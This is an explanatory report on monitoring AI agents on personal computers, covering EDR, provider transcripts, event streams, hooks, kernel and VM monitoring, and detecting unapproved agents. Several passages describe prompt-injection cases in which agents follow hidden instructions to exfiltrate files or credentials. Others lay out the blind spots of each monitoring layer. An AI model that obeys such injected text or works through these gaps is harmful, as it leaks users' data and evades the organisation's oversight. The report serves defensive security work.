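# Endpoint Visibility for AI Agents: Data Access, Lineage and Context-Based Control

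## AI agents on a personal computer and the data they can reach

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Many agents now run on an endpoint, which is a computer that a person works on, such as a laptop or workstation. There they open files, start other programs and send data over the network, often without a person approving each step. Endpoint visibility means recording those actions on the machine itself, so that someone can find out what the agent read, where that data came from and what happened to it. Software can also use this record to decide whether to allow an agent's next action.

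Investigators asked these questions about people and ordinary programs before agents existed. They are harder to answer for an agent because a single instruction can set off hundreds of file accesses, and the agent's language model can write output based on what it read without repeating any of it word for word.

### Processes, files and the kernel

A running program is a process. A process can start other processes, called its children, and the operating system keeps track of which process started which. Files hold data that outlasts a process, and each file has a name and a location on the disk. To reach the disk or the network, an ordinary process has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request it makes to the kernel is a system call. To show a contract on the screen, a word processor makes a system call to open the file and others to read it. Sending the contract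 to a server takes further system calls to open a network connection and write data to it.

The kernel checks such requests against permissions, which on a typical laptop depend mainly on the user account running the process. A system call does not include the program's reason for opening a file. If an analyst's account may open a folder, a program that the analyst starts can generally open it too, whether it is a text editor or something downloaded an hour ago. Operating systems have added finer controls, such as a prompt before an application may use the camera, but the account remains the main boundary.

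### The agent loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a working definition of an agent as software that connects to a language model (over the network or on the same machine), runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as the file system or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines fit this definition.

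On each turn of the loop, the agent's software sends the model its context, a text that contains the user's instruction, a description of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as reading a particular file. The model cannot access the disk itself, so the agent's software, an ordinary process on the laptop, carries out the request through system calls and adds the result to the context for the next turn. In most commercial agents the model runs on the provider's servers, so when the agent reads a file, some or all of its contents usually go to the provider before the agent has written or posted anything. If the model runs locally, the contents can stay on the laptop.

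The difference between agents and chatbots is one of degree. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex, OpenAI's agent, with ChatGPT during one week in June 2026. In Codex, 60.3% of turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT.

The shell, the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs, is the most general tool an agent can have. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a field study of Microsoft's engineers, describes Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI as tools whose agents execute commands on the user's behalf. A short tool call can leave out much of what a shell command does. For example, the call may contain only the name of a script that opens a hundred files.

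Agents also get tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server often runs on the user's own laptop, where the agent starts it as a child process and exchanges messages with it. A running agent is therefore often a tree of processes, with MCP servers and shells under the agent and further programs under the shells. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created up to February 2026, in which tools that change something, rather than look something up, grew from 27% to 65% of usage. Some agents work in the cloud and leave no process tree on the laptop. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs tests on remote machines.

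### Acting with the user's rights

Since the user starts the agent, its process normally runs under the user's account with all of that account's rights. The same is true of local MCP servers and every script the agent launches. If a person asks an agent to tidy up a presentation, the kernel's permissions also allow it to open the tax returns in the next folder.

An agent on a laptop can also reach data stored online. Laptops store access tokens, which prove to an online service that the user has logged in, and an agent that can use a token can get into the mailbox or code repository behind it. Microsoft made this point in February 2026 in its guidance on OpenClaw, an agent that people install and host themselves. Microsoft also lists three elements of an agent's power, which are its tokens, its tools, and its ability to make changes that persist from one run to the next, such as scheduled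 tasks and altered configuration.

None of this is technically necessary, since an organisation can confine an agent to certain folders or require approval for some actions. Microsoft, which sells endpoint security software, goes further with OpenClaw, advising users to run it only on a separate physical or virtual machine, with dedicated credentials and no sensitive data. But people install agents largely for what they can reach, and an agent cannot summarise the customer's folder without access to it.

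### How many people run agents

Software developers took up agents first. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from JetBrains, which sells such tools, reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed were using coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use at work, 37% in April 2026, up from 14% in the site's 2025 survey. Stack Overflow also polled students and academic researchers, which may explain some of the gap, but only 40% of its developers reported daily use. The rise since 2025 is also uncertain. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its annual survey, so the respondents are not a random sample of developers.

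Agents were still uncommon in the wider population this spring. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 US adults in March for the research institute Epoch AI. Among those who had used an AI service in the past week, 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. About half of all adults had used AI that week, so this group is only 4 or 5% of the adult population. The pool of potential users is much larger. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of US workers in Gallup's second-quarter survey used AI in their role and 15% used it daily. Among the workers who used AI, 16% used it for automation, which overlaps with agent use but is not the same.

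OpenAI's own data show fast growth from this low base. Johnston and colleagues, who work for the company as staff or paid contractors, found that weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Among people active on either ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, 17.3% of those with business accounts had used Codex, against fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in early June. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers, who mostly used it to produce documents such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts.

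These figures combine agents on the user's own computer with agents in the cloud, so the number of people who run one locally is unknown. Cyberhaven's *Endpoint AI Agents* (2026) covers only endpoints and reports that companies' adoption of AI applications there grew by 509% in a year. The report doesn't give a starting level, and Cyberhaven sells software for monitoring such agents.

### What security software on the endpoint was built to watch

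Many organisations already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on a computer and looks for signs of an attack. The search queries that Microsoft published with its OpenClaw guidance illustrate the data involved. They use records of processes, files and network connections, with the time, the device, the user account and often the full command that started a program. One query looks for an agent that has started a shell or a download tool. This is ordinary work for a coding agent, though it would be alarming in a word processor. Microsoft tells analysts to separate expected cases from suspicious ones by what the new process does next, such as whether it touches stored passwords. The file query looks only for files and folders that a program created or modified, so it would miss an agent that only read a salary spreadsheet.

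Data loss prevention (DLP) software focuses on sensitive data rather than on attackers. An organisation classifies its sensitive data, and the software raises an alert or blocks the transfer when that data is about to leave. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* traces the idea to the early 2000s, when data could leave an office by only a few routes, such as email and USB drives. Today's products monitor endpoints, network traffic and cloud storage. Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that users traditionally opened information, downloaded it and sent it to someone outside, but that agents no longer follow this pattern. Organisations keep limited records even of simpler uses of AI. In an October 2026 survey of more than 433 IT professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance and Jazz, a DLP seller, only 29% could routinely report how often employees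 had sent sensitive data to AI tools over 30 days.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text in its context. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. An attacker does not need access to the agent, only a way to plant the text where the agent will come across it, such as on a web page or in an attachment. Microsoft and others call this method indirect prompt injection. Microsoft describes agents that regularly fetch posts from a shared feed, so that one malicious post can reach many of them at once. Injected text can also change what an agent stores in its memory, which makes the effect outlast the task. Canale and Soulis point to benchmarks in which agents with tools followed injected instructions in a substantial share of cases.

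An agent influenced by injected text can act without violating any permissions. It can open files the user may open and send them over connections the user may make, so the kernel's permission checks allow both actions. The origin of data therefore matters because it helps show whether the data is confidential and shows who could have put instructions in it.

### An example: the customer summary

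Later sections return to this invented example. An analyst asks an agent to summarise a folder for a customer. The folder holds a price list, a contract and a salary spreadsheet, which a colleague once used to estimate costs and never removed. The agent runs a script that extracts text from the folder, and the script's output enters the model's context. The agent then writes a summary, saves it as a new file and posts it to an online workspace shared with the customer.

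Work like this is common. In July 2026 Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Among those whose job involves reading work documents, 39% used AI for it. Across all the tasks in the survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. These figures cover chatbots as well as agents, but they suggest the analyst may not read the summary closely enough to notice a stray salary figure.

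The analyst has permission to take every step, and no single step looks like theft. Cyberhaven argues that the risk in agents' work generally follows this pattern: an agent reads a confidential file, passes the contents to an outside service, reformats the result and sends it on, and no step alone would set off a traditional alert. Cyberhaven is a vendor and gives no measurements to support this, but the description fits the customer summary well. A bare list of events omits the details needed to tell whether anything went wrong here.

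What the agent read is unclear, because the script may have opened all three files or skipped the spreadsheet. It may also have opened the spreadsheet and printed only the column headings, in which case a process on the laptop read the salaries but the model never received them.

It is equally unclear from the folder alone where the files came from. The spreadsheet could be an export from the payroll system, saved under an unrelated name. The customer could have emailed the contract. In that case, someone outside the company wrote text that entered the model's context, and could have hidden an instruction in it to include everything else in the folder.

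The summary might quote a salary, state an average labour cost that the model calculated from the salaries, or contain nothing from the spreadsheet. Searching the summary for the original figures would find a quoted salary but not the average. Data may also have ended up outside the shared workspace. If the model runs on a provider's servers, whatever the script printed was sent there too. The script may also have left a temporary copy of the text on the analyst's disk.

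## Where an agent can be observed from, and what each place misses

Software can record the customer summary at several stages, from the model's tool calls to the system calls and network traffic they lead to. The stage determines what the record contains and who has to cooperate, since an employer controls its own network but not a model provider's servers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is a useful example at every stage because Anthropic has documented what each kind of Cowork record contains and, in several places, what it lacks.

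### The network

An organisation can watch traffic at a gateway, a machine through which its computers reach the internet, or with filtering software on each computer. Either method shows at least which addresses a computer contacted, when, and how much data was transferred. To read encrypted contents, the organisation needs a proxy that ends the encrypted connection, inspects the text and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. The computer has to trust the proxy's certificate (the file that proves a server's identity), so the organisation must control the computer's settings as well as the network. Some applications block this inspection by accepting only certificates their makers have chosen, which is called certificate pinning.

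When an agent uses a remote model, tool results are sent to the model as part of the context. A proxy that decrypts this traffic could therefore capture any text the script printed from the analyst's folder, but not the contents of a file the script opened without printing. If the model runs on the laptop, the requests never reach the gateway.

Some security software reads the same traffic on the endpoint. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* describes an EDR feature that intercepts this traffic and picks out prompts and responses for supported AI applications, including desktop and command-line ones. The feature reports what it detects but doesn't block it. It also ignores file attachments and skips anything larger than 1 MiB, which a request with a long context may exceed.

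A monitor that checks only destinations can miss a leak to an approved address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a flaw in Cowork, which an outside party reported. Cowork restricted the addresses its code could contact, but it had to allow Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that checked destinations allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic then added a proxy on the user's side that accepts only requests with the session's own token. It could not make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program.

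### The provider's transcripts

A provider that runs the model receives every context and produces every tool call, so it can assemble a session transcript without installing anything on the user's computer. Anthropic offers such transcripts to organisations on its Enterprise plan through the Compliance API, which auditors and security products can use to fetch records.

The Compliance API began covering Cowork in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the first beta to 3 August, for Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone, which run in the cloud. Coverage of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines followed on 11 August, and coverage of both products left beta on 26 August. An older help page, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, still says the Compliance API does not capture Cowork activity, but that is out of date, and the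 newer *Claude Cowork architecture overview* confirms the coverage. Some of the confusion may come from the separate audit log, whose export still contained no Cowork events according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a vendor's guide last updated in September.

According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's responses, the tool calls and the text of their results. For the customer summary, an auditor would find the analyst's request, the command that started the script, the script's printed output and the summary itself. By default, the Compliance API cuts off each tool input and result after 10,000 bytes, or very roughly 1,500 words of English. If the script printed a long price list before the salaries, the transcript could omit the salaries. The auditor can raise the limit to about 1 MiB. Images and PDFs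 appear only as placeholders, and the transcript leaves out the model's reasoning and the standing instructions that Anthropic's software gives the model.

The more basic limit is that Anthropic reconstructs a local session from the requests that reach its servers, so the transcript covers what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". If the script printed only the spreadsheet's column headings, the transcript would contain those headings but no separate entry showing that the script opened the file. If it printed nothing from the spreadsheet, an auditor might find no sign of the spreadsheet beyond the text of the command.

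The Compliance API does not return Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or sessions under an agreement that Anthropic retains no data. It captures local sessions only while the user is signed in with the organisation's Enterprise account, so it misses sessions an employee runs from a personal account on the same laptop. The organisation also has to switch the API on beforehand, as Anthropic warns that administrators cannot later fill in local sessions from a period when it was off.

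Providers can use the same position to block requests. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a feature, in beta from 5 August 2026, that sends the conversation to a server run by the customer or its security vendor before the model processes it. Anthropic then waits, for five seconds by default, for the server to allow or deny the request. An additional setting adds a check after the model has produced tool calls and before any of them runs. A customer could then block a command without any software on the laptop, but the decision would have to be based on the command's text, which for a script may be little more than a file name. The server receives text extracted from attachments, but no images or raw files.

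### The agent's own event stream

The agent's software has details that never go to the model, such as who approved an action and how long it took. It can report these while it works, provided that its maker has built in a way to do so. Cowork uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a collector, which is a server the organisation operates or rents. By default the exporter runs on the user's computer and uses its network connection, so the collector has to be reachable from wherever the employee is working. Anthropic lists six events:

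- `user_prompt`: the user submits a prompt.
- `assistant_response`: the model completes a response that contains text.
- `api_request`: Cowork sends a request to the model; the event includes the number of tokens and an estimated cost.
- `api_error`: a request to the model fails.
- `tool_decision`: the user, an existing permission or an automatic classifier allows or refuses a tool call.
- `tool_result`: a tool finishes; the event includes whether it succeeded and how long it took.

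A single prompt can produce dozens of events, so Cowork attaches the same identifier, `prompt.id`, to every event that follows from a prompt. Filtering on that identifier would return the analyst's request, the calls to the model, the permission to run the script, the script's result, and the saving and posting of the summary. An investigator sorts these events by time and uses a sequence number to break ties. The sequence number alone is unreliable because it restarts when a paused session resumes, even though the session identifier stays the same.

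The shared identifier links an action to the prompt that started the work, but that prompt may not have caused the action. If the customer's contract contained a hidden instruction to send the whole folder somewhere, the resulting upload would carry the `prompt.id` of the analyst's innocent request.

The stream also records nothing below the level of the tool call. A `tool_result` event for the script records that a command ran for, say, four seconds and succeeded, but doesn't list the files the command opened. A setting on each device controls how much the stream records of the command itself and of the text of prompts. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that, with content capture off, the stream still includes the paths of folders that a user connected, but doesn't say the same of individual files.

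Anthropic recommends the Compliance API for retrieving session content, and organisations can run the event stream alongside it. The event stream is better suited to alerts because events arrive as the work happens, whereas an auditor has to request transcripts, which usually become available within minutes.

### Hooks, and how Microsoft Defender uses them

Events only report what an agent does. A hook is a point where the agent pauses so that outside code can inspect an action and sometimes stop it. In Claude Code, for example, a hook can run a command or contact a web address before a tool runs.

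Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, has used such hooks since June 2026, when *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced the feature as a preview alongside an inventory of local agents. Microsoft says Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's response for prompt injection. In block mode it stops the action, notifies the user and alerts the security team, while in audit mode it only sends the alert and lets the action continue. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a web page whose hidden text tells it to read a local file of secrets and post the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves.

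This feature could catch a hidden instruction in the customer's contract the same way, once the script had printed it. It would not catch a stray salary figure, because it looks for malicious instructions and the spreadsheet contains none. It also inspects nothing between the tool call and the response. Microsoft describes the scans as quick checks at set points, not continuous monitoring of the agent's process, so a script could open a hundred files between two checks. The blog post *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* therefore treats hooks as an addition to EDR, not a replacement for it.

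The arrangement depends on the agent's maker, because Microsoft requires an agent that supports hooks. It also requires Windows and an active Defender Antivirus. Microsoft's preview documentation lists only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. The independent blog jeffreyappel.nl lists six, including the Code mode of Claude Desktop and extensions for the code editor VS Code. Neither list includes Cowork.

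For some agents without suitable hooks, Defender can inspect network traffic instead. According to jeffreyappel.nl, it checks messages between the agent and the model service for prompt injection. The supported applications are OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop. Defender cannot inspect traffic from agents that use certificate pinning or HTTP/3. Administrators have to turn this inspection on separately from the hooks.

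Attackers can also exploit hooks, because hooks run code automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded software project contained a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

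### The operating system

Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, so monitoring at the kernel level can cover the script's own file accesses without help from the agent or the model's provider. It requires administrator rights on the computer and an operating system facility for this kind of monitoring.

On Linux, kernel-level monitoring often uses eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program is safe to run, including that it will finish. The program can then run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a system call, and record which process opened which file or connected to which address. If it is attached to the kernel's security checks, it can also block the action. Researchers have used eBPF to build agent monitors such as AgentSight, which compares an agent's system calls with its messages to the model.

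Apple discourages security companies from running their own code in the kernel. Its Endpoint Security framework sends approved software outside the kernel events such as a process starting or a file being opened, renamed or deleted. Some events are only notifications. For others, macOS waits for the software to allow or deny the action, which it must do before a deadline. Apple must grant the vendor permission to use the framework, and the computer's user or administrator must give the software full disk access. The framework doesn't cover ordinary internet connections, so vendors add a separate network filter. Quilr, a security vendor, publishes installation checks for its Mac software that include full disk access, a content filter and Quilr's own certificates.

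On Windows, a file-system filter is a kernel driver that receives file operations before and after the system carries them out and can block them. Event Tracing for Windows is a general logging system that the kernel and many applications use to record their activity. It can supply events about processes, files and connections, but it cannot stop an action and may drop events when the computer is busy.

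Cyberhaven's *Visibility Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that Apple and Microsoft have narrowed monitoring software's access to the kernel, "with good reason". An error in kernel code can crash the whole computer. Cyberhaven adds that few vendors manage to collect enough detail within these limits without slowing the device. The company benefits if customers believe this, but monitoring software can in fact use only the events that the operating system provides.

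The larger weakness of this level is that it records events without the context needed to interpret them. Shteinberg points out that local agents run as ordinary processes and give security teams little context. A file monitor can record that a Python script opened the salary spreadsheet at 10:42, but that record does not include the analyst's request or show whether any salary entered the model's context.

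### Cowork's virtual machine

Operating-system monitoring also stops at the boundary of its own kernel. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own kernel, files and processes. A program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host, the real computer it runs on. When Cowork launched in January 2026, everything, including the agent loop, ran inside a Linux virtual machine. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and one settings folder, and passwords and tokens stayed on the host.

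Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved out local MCP servers, which had been harder to audit there, tended to break when the virtual machine was updated and sometimes needed a database on the host. In a local session today, the agent loop, web fetches, local MCP servers, and file reads and writes in connected folders all run directly on the user's computer. Shell commands and any code Claude writes run in the virtual machine.

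What EDR can record therefore depends on how the agent does a job. If Cowork reads the contract with its own file tool, a process on the host opens the file and EDR can record it. If Claude writes a script to extract the text, the script runs in the virtual machine and appears to the host's security software as part of what Anthropic calls "an opaque hypervisor process". The folder is still on the host's disk, so a file monitor may register that the virtualisation software opened the file, but it could not identify the program inside the virtual machine that requested it. Spektion, a security vendor, lists other traces that Cowork leaves on Windows, such as a service program signed by Anthropic, virtual disk files and logs. An investigator can use these to establish that Cowork is installed and has run, but they provide little information about what it did with a particular file.

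The transcript and the event stream can both contain the script's command, and the transcript can also contain its output, but neither lists the files the script opened. A monitor inside the virtual machine could list them, though it would presumably need Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's engineers describe exported event logs as their current mitigation but concede that these are not the same as live monitoring. They advise anyone building a similar product to expect customers to ask about this early on.

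The isolation also has benefits. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested Claude Code, which runs without such a virtual machine, by tricking an employee into pasting a malicious prompt. The prompt listed ordinary setup steps, but it also asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Host monitoring could have recorded that the file was opened, but Anthropic concludes that only barriers around the agent would have stopped the attack, such as keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the upload.

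### Sessions that run in the cloud

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced that Cowork could run sessions remotely and continue them after the user closed the laptop. Cloud sessions have since become the default. Existing desktop installations can still run local sessions, but on the individual Pro and Max plans this applies only to tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026. On Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable cloud sessions.

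In a cloud session, both the agent loop and the code it writes run in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. If the agent needs a file from the laptop, it sends a request to the Claude Desktop app there, which can open files only in folders the user has connected. EDR could record the app opening the contract, but the reading, summarising and posting would happen off the laptop. If the files were already in an online service that the agent reached through a connector, Anthropic's servers would fetch them directly, without involving the laptop. Anthropic says that EDR cannot observe cloud sessions and tells organisations whose compliance depends on endpoint visibility to allow for this before they adopt Cowork.

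### Can only the endpoint show what agents do?

Cyberhaven argues that presence on the endpoint is the only way to learn what agents do with sensitive data, because agents act there, network tools miss those actions, and no other record holds them. The company says cloud logs show where data ended up and network traffic shows that something moved, but neither identifies the agent, the file and the circumstances.

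Many agents act on the endpoint. Cyberhaven's own research found that 49.5% of developers were using desktop-based coding assistants by December 2025, up from about 20% at the start of that year. But where a product runs can change. Cowork ran only on users' computers when it launched in January, and by October it ran in the cloud by default. An endpoint monitor that covered all of an analyst's Cowork tasks in the spring could have missed most of them by the autumn, even if the analyst was still asking for the same things.

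A network gateway has no traffic to inspect when a script reads a file and sends nothing, and without decryption it cannot distinguish a salary from a price list. These gaps matter less for agents with remote models, because any information about a file that reaches the model must be sent to its provider. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both inspect these messages on the endpoint, which partly supports Cyberhaven's case for observing agents there, although a company proxy that can decrypt the connection could read the same messages.

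The claim that no other record exists is the least convincing. The Compliance API did not cover Cowork or Claude Code when Cyberhaven published its argument in May 2026, but it does now. If Claude reads a file with its own file tool, the transcript contains the file's path and the text returned, and the session record identifies the user. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of products that use the API, including security products from CrowdStrike and from Cyberhaven itself. Cyberhaven's product applies the company's data classification to employees' chats, files and projects.

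Monitoring software also cannot follow the script inside Cowork's virtual machine, even when it is installed on the same computer. When a cloud session uses only online files, the laptop may hold no record of the agent's work, and the provider's transcript may be the only detailed one.

A narrower version of the argument holds up better. The endpoint is often the only place to record what a local script did with files whose contents never reached the model. It is also often the only place to record agents that have no provider transcript, such as one that uses a model on the laptop or an employee's personal account. Even where transcripts exist, Cyberhaven's point still applies that the endpoint can hold the history of a file before an AI tool received it and after it left. In the customer summary, the transcript might contain every salary the model read but not show that the spreadsheet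 came from the payroll system. The endpoint is still not sufficient on its own, and an organisation that uses both local and cloud agents will need records from more than one of the places below.

| Place | What it can record | Whose cooperation it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network or gateway | Destinations, times and amounts of data; with decryption, messages to and from a remote model | Whoever runs the network; for decryption, also whoever manages the computer | File access that sends nothing; pinned connections; traffic between a cloud agent and other online services |
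| Provider's transcripts | Prompts, responses, tool calls and the text of their results, for local and cloud sessions | The model's provider, and a user signed in to the organisation's account | Files a script opens without returning their contents; images and PDFs; excluded sessions and personal accounts |
| Agent's event stream | Prompts, model requests, permission decisions and tool results, linked in Cowork by `prompt.id` | The agent's maker, and an administrator who sets up the export | What happens inside a command; file paths, if content capture is off |
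| Agent's hooks | The prompt, each tool call before it runs and the response afterwards, with a chance to block | The agent's maker | What a command does between the two checks; agents without hooks |
| Operating system | Processes, file operations and connections of any local program, often with a chance to block | The operating system's maker, and an administrator of the computer | The instruction behind an action; whether data reached the model; programs inside a virtual machine; work done in the cloud |

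## Finding agents on a computer and telling their actions from the user's

To interpret a record that a Python script opened the salary spreadsheet, an investigator needs to know whether the laptop had an AI agent on it, and whether the agent or the analyst ran the script. Finding Claude Code on the laptop doesn't answer the second question, because the analyst may have run the script by hand. A list of installed software can also miss an agent, since a short script that calls a language model may be one.

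Finding agents and telling their actions from the user's are both hard because an agent normally runs under the user's account, so the record shows the same account whichever of them acted. The process often provides little more information, since many agents run inside general-purpose programs such as the Python interpreter or VS Code. For example, a developer can type a command into VS Code's built-in terminal while an agent in the same editor runs an identical one. Both commands then run in shells below the editor in the process tree.

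### Unapproved agents

Shadow IT is software that employees use without approval, and shadow AI is the same for AI tools. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Much of that use probably involved chatbots. For agents, they cite a vendor that measured nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. Some of the servers it found were missing from the organisations' central inventories.

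Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could make shadow IT grow exponentially, because an agent can build tools that nobody approved, and some of those tools may build others. In their model, an organisation has X unapproved tools in a given month and retires a share δ of them. A fraction φ of the tools can create new tools without a person, at a rate of σ each. In addition, A employees with unapproved agents create ρ new tools each. The following month's total is therefore

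(1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA.

If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially even when the number of employees stays the same. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, raising the share retired each month from 5% to 15% stops the exponential growth, but the total still settles at ten tools per employee, ten times the level for shadow IT without agents. They know of no measurement of σ, so the model can't predict what will happen in a real company. Its practical point is that an organisation cannot deliberately retire a tool it has not found.

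### Defender's inventory of known agents

The easiest agents to find are commercial products with known names and files. Defender for Endpoint keeps an inventory of them. In June 2026, Microsoft listed the following as supported:

- **Command-line agents:** Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenCode and Antigravity CLI.
- **Desktop applications:** ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop, Codex Desktop, Ollama Desktop and Poe Desktop.
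- **Code editors:** Cursor, Antigravity IDE and Windsurf.
- **VS Code extensions:** Claude Code, Cline, Codex, Gemini Code Assist, GitHub Copilot and Roo Code.
- **OpenClaw and similar agents:** OpenClaw, Clawpilot and Claw/Nanobot.

Defender can also find the MCP servers that some of these agents use. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) reports that the registry in Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, supports a similar number of local agent types, more than 20 counting MCP servers.

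Like Defender's scans through hooks, the inventory requires Windows and an active Defender Antivirus. It also requires a Plan 2 licence, and Microsoft's June documentation still listed it as a preview. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so if one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on the same device, it appears once. Microsoft says each entry includes the agent's version, its process, when Defender first detected it, and whether it approves its own actions automatically. The inventory itself raises no alerts.

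An inventory entry shows that an agent is present, but not what it did. Defender can also map the resources an agent might reach, based on the permissions of the people who use the device. One of Microsoft's sample queries links an agent to every user with credentials on its device, so on a shared computer it could return people who have never started the agent. A home-made agent would not appear, because Microsoft's list contains only named products.

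### Behavioural twins

EDR software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, but this may not work for agents that no list includes. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands in a shell. Canale and Soulis argue that this behaviour cannot identify an agent, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI.

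A detector can observe a program's identity and behaviour. Identity is anything that names a product or service, such as a publisher's signature or the address of a remote server. Behaviour is everything else it can observe, including the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number and timing of connections. Two programs are twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so if one twin is an agent and the other is not, it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

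Canale and Soulis admit that this follows trivially from the definitions. Its importance depends on how much ordinary software comes close to being a twin, and a lot of the software on developers' computers does. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over encrypted connections and runs their installation scripts in a shell. A test runner or an administrator's automation script can look much the same.

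The argument is weaker against detectors that measure behaviour in more detail. Language models stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent often runs a command just after an answer ends. Ordinary automation may not show the same timing pattern. Canale and Soulis accept that such timing could separate real agents from real automation, but they did not test a detector that uses it. They point out that a program on the endpoint can usually look up the name of the remote service directly, which takes less work than inferring it from timing.

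The name of the service a process connects to is not enough to identify an agent either. A connection to Anthropic's servers shows that a process uses a model, but a simple chat program makes the same connection and never accesses a file.

### How Agent Detector combines evidence

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, to use both kinds of evidence. It is designed to scan a computer every hour with system-level rights. It reads only information that Windows and the installed software already keep, and does not read prompts or the contents of files. It relies on a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services. When it finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user.

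For each open connection, Windows lists the process and the remote address but not the name of the service. Agent Detector looks for the name in the DNS cache, where Windows stores the addresses of sites the computer has recently looked up. It can recognise connections to Anthropic's API without the cache, because Anthropic publishes address ranges that it uses only for that API. Many other providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers are shared by unrelated websites, so without a name, an address there is weak evidence of which service the process is using.

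Agent Detector then checks three other kinds of evidence:

- **Configuration** includes files that declare MCP servers, and settings that tell an agent where to send its requests. If such a setting contains an unknown address, the agent may be using a relay, a server that passes requests on to a model provider.
- **Installed software** includes applications, editor extensions and code packages.
- **Execution history** includes Windows' own traces of recently run programs and the dates on which an agent's history folders last changed.

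A home-made script may leave no trace in any of these places. In that case, Agent Detector reports a probable agent if a process is connected to a model and has a shell or an interpreter among its children or grandchildren. It considers behaviour only after establishing by other means that the process uses a model, so it avoids flagging twins.

Agents leave very different amounts of evidence. On the same laptop, Claude Code left traces in its process name, the shells it ran, its connection, its installed extensions, its settings and its history. A short Python agent with the same basic behaviour left only a connection and a shell.

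### The test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. They ran the whole set five times with a standard user's rights and five times as an administrator, all on one Windows 11 laptop.

Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection open to a real model service, contacted it every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. They used invalid keys, so no model answered. Some variants used a relay, an MCP server, an automated browser, or a local server in place of a remote model. The three AI components were a process that loaded software for running a model, a standalone MCP server, and a program that contacted a model but had no tools. The ordinary workloads were three twins of the agents, five common developer tasks, and a loop of `git` commands that had inherited a setting with a model's address.

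For comparison, they wrote three simple detectors. The first looked only for the file names of known AI programs. The second flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell below it in the process tree. The third applied the same test to every process. The table shows the results with a standard user's rights. A detection counts if it occurred in at least three of the five runs.

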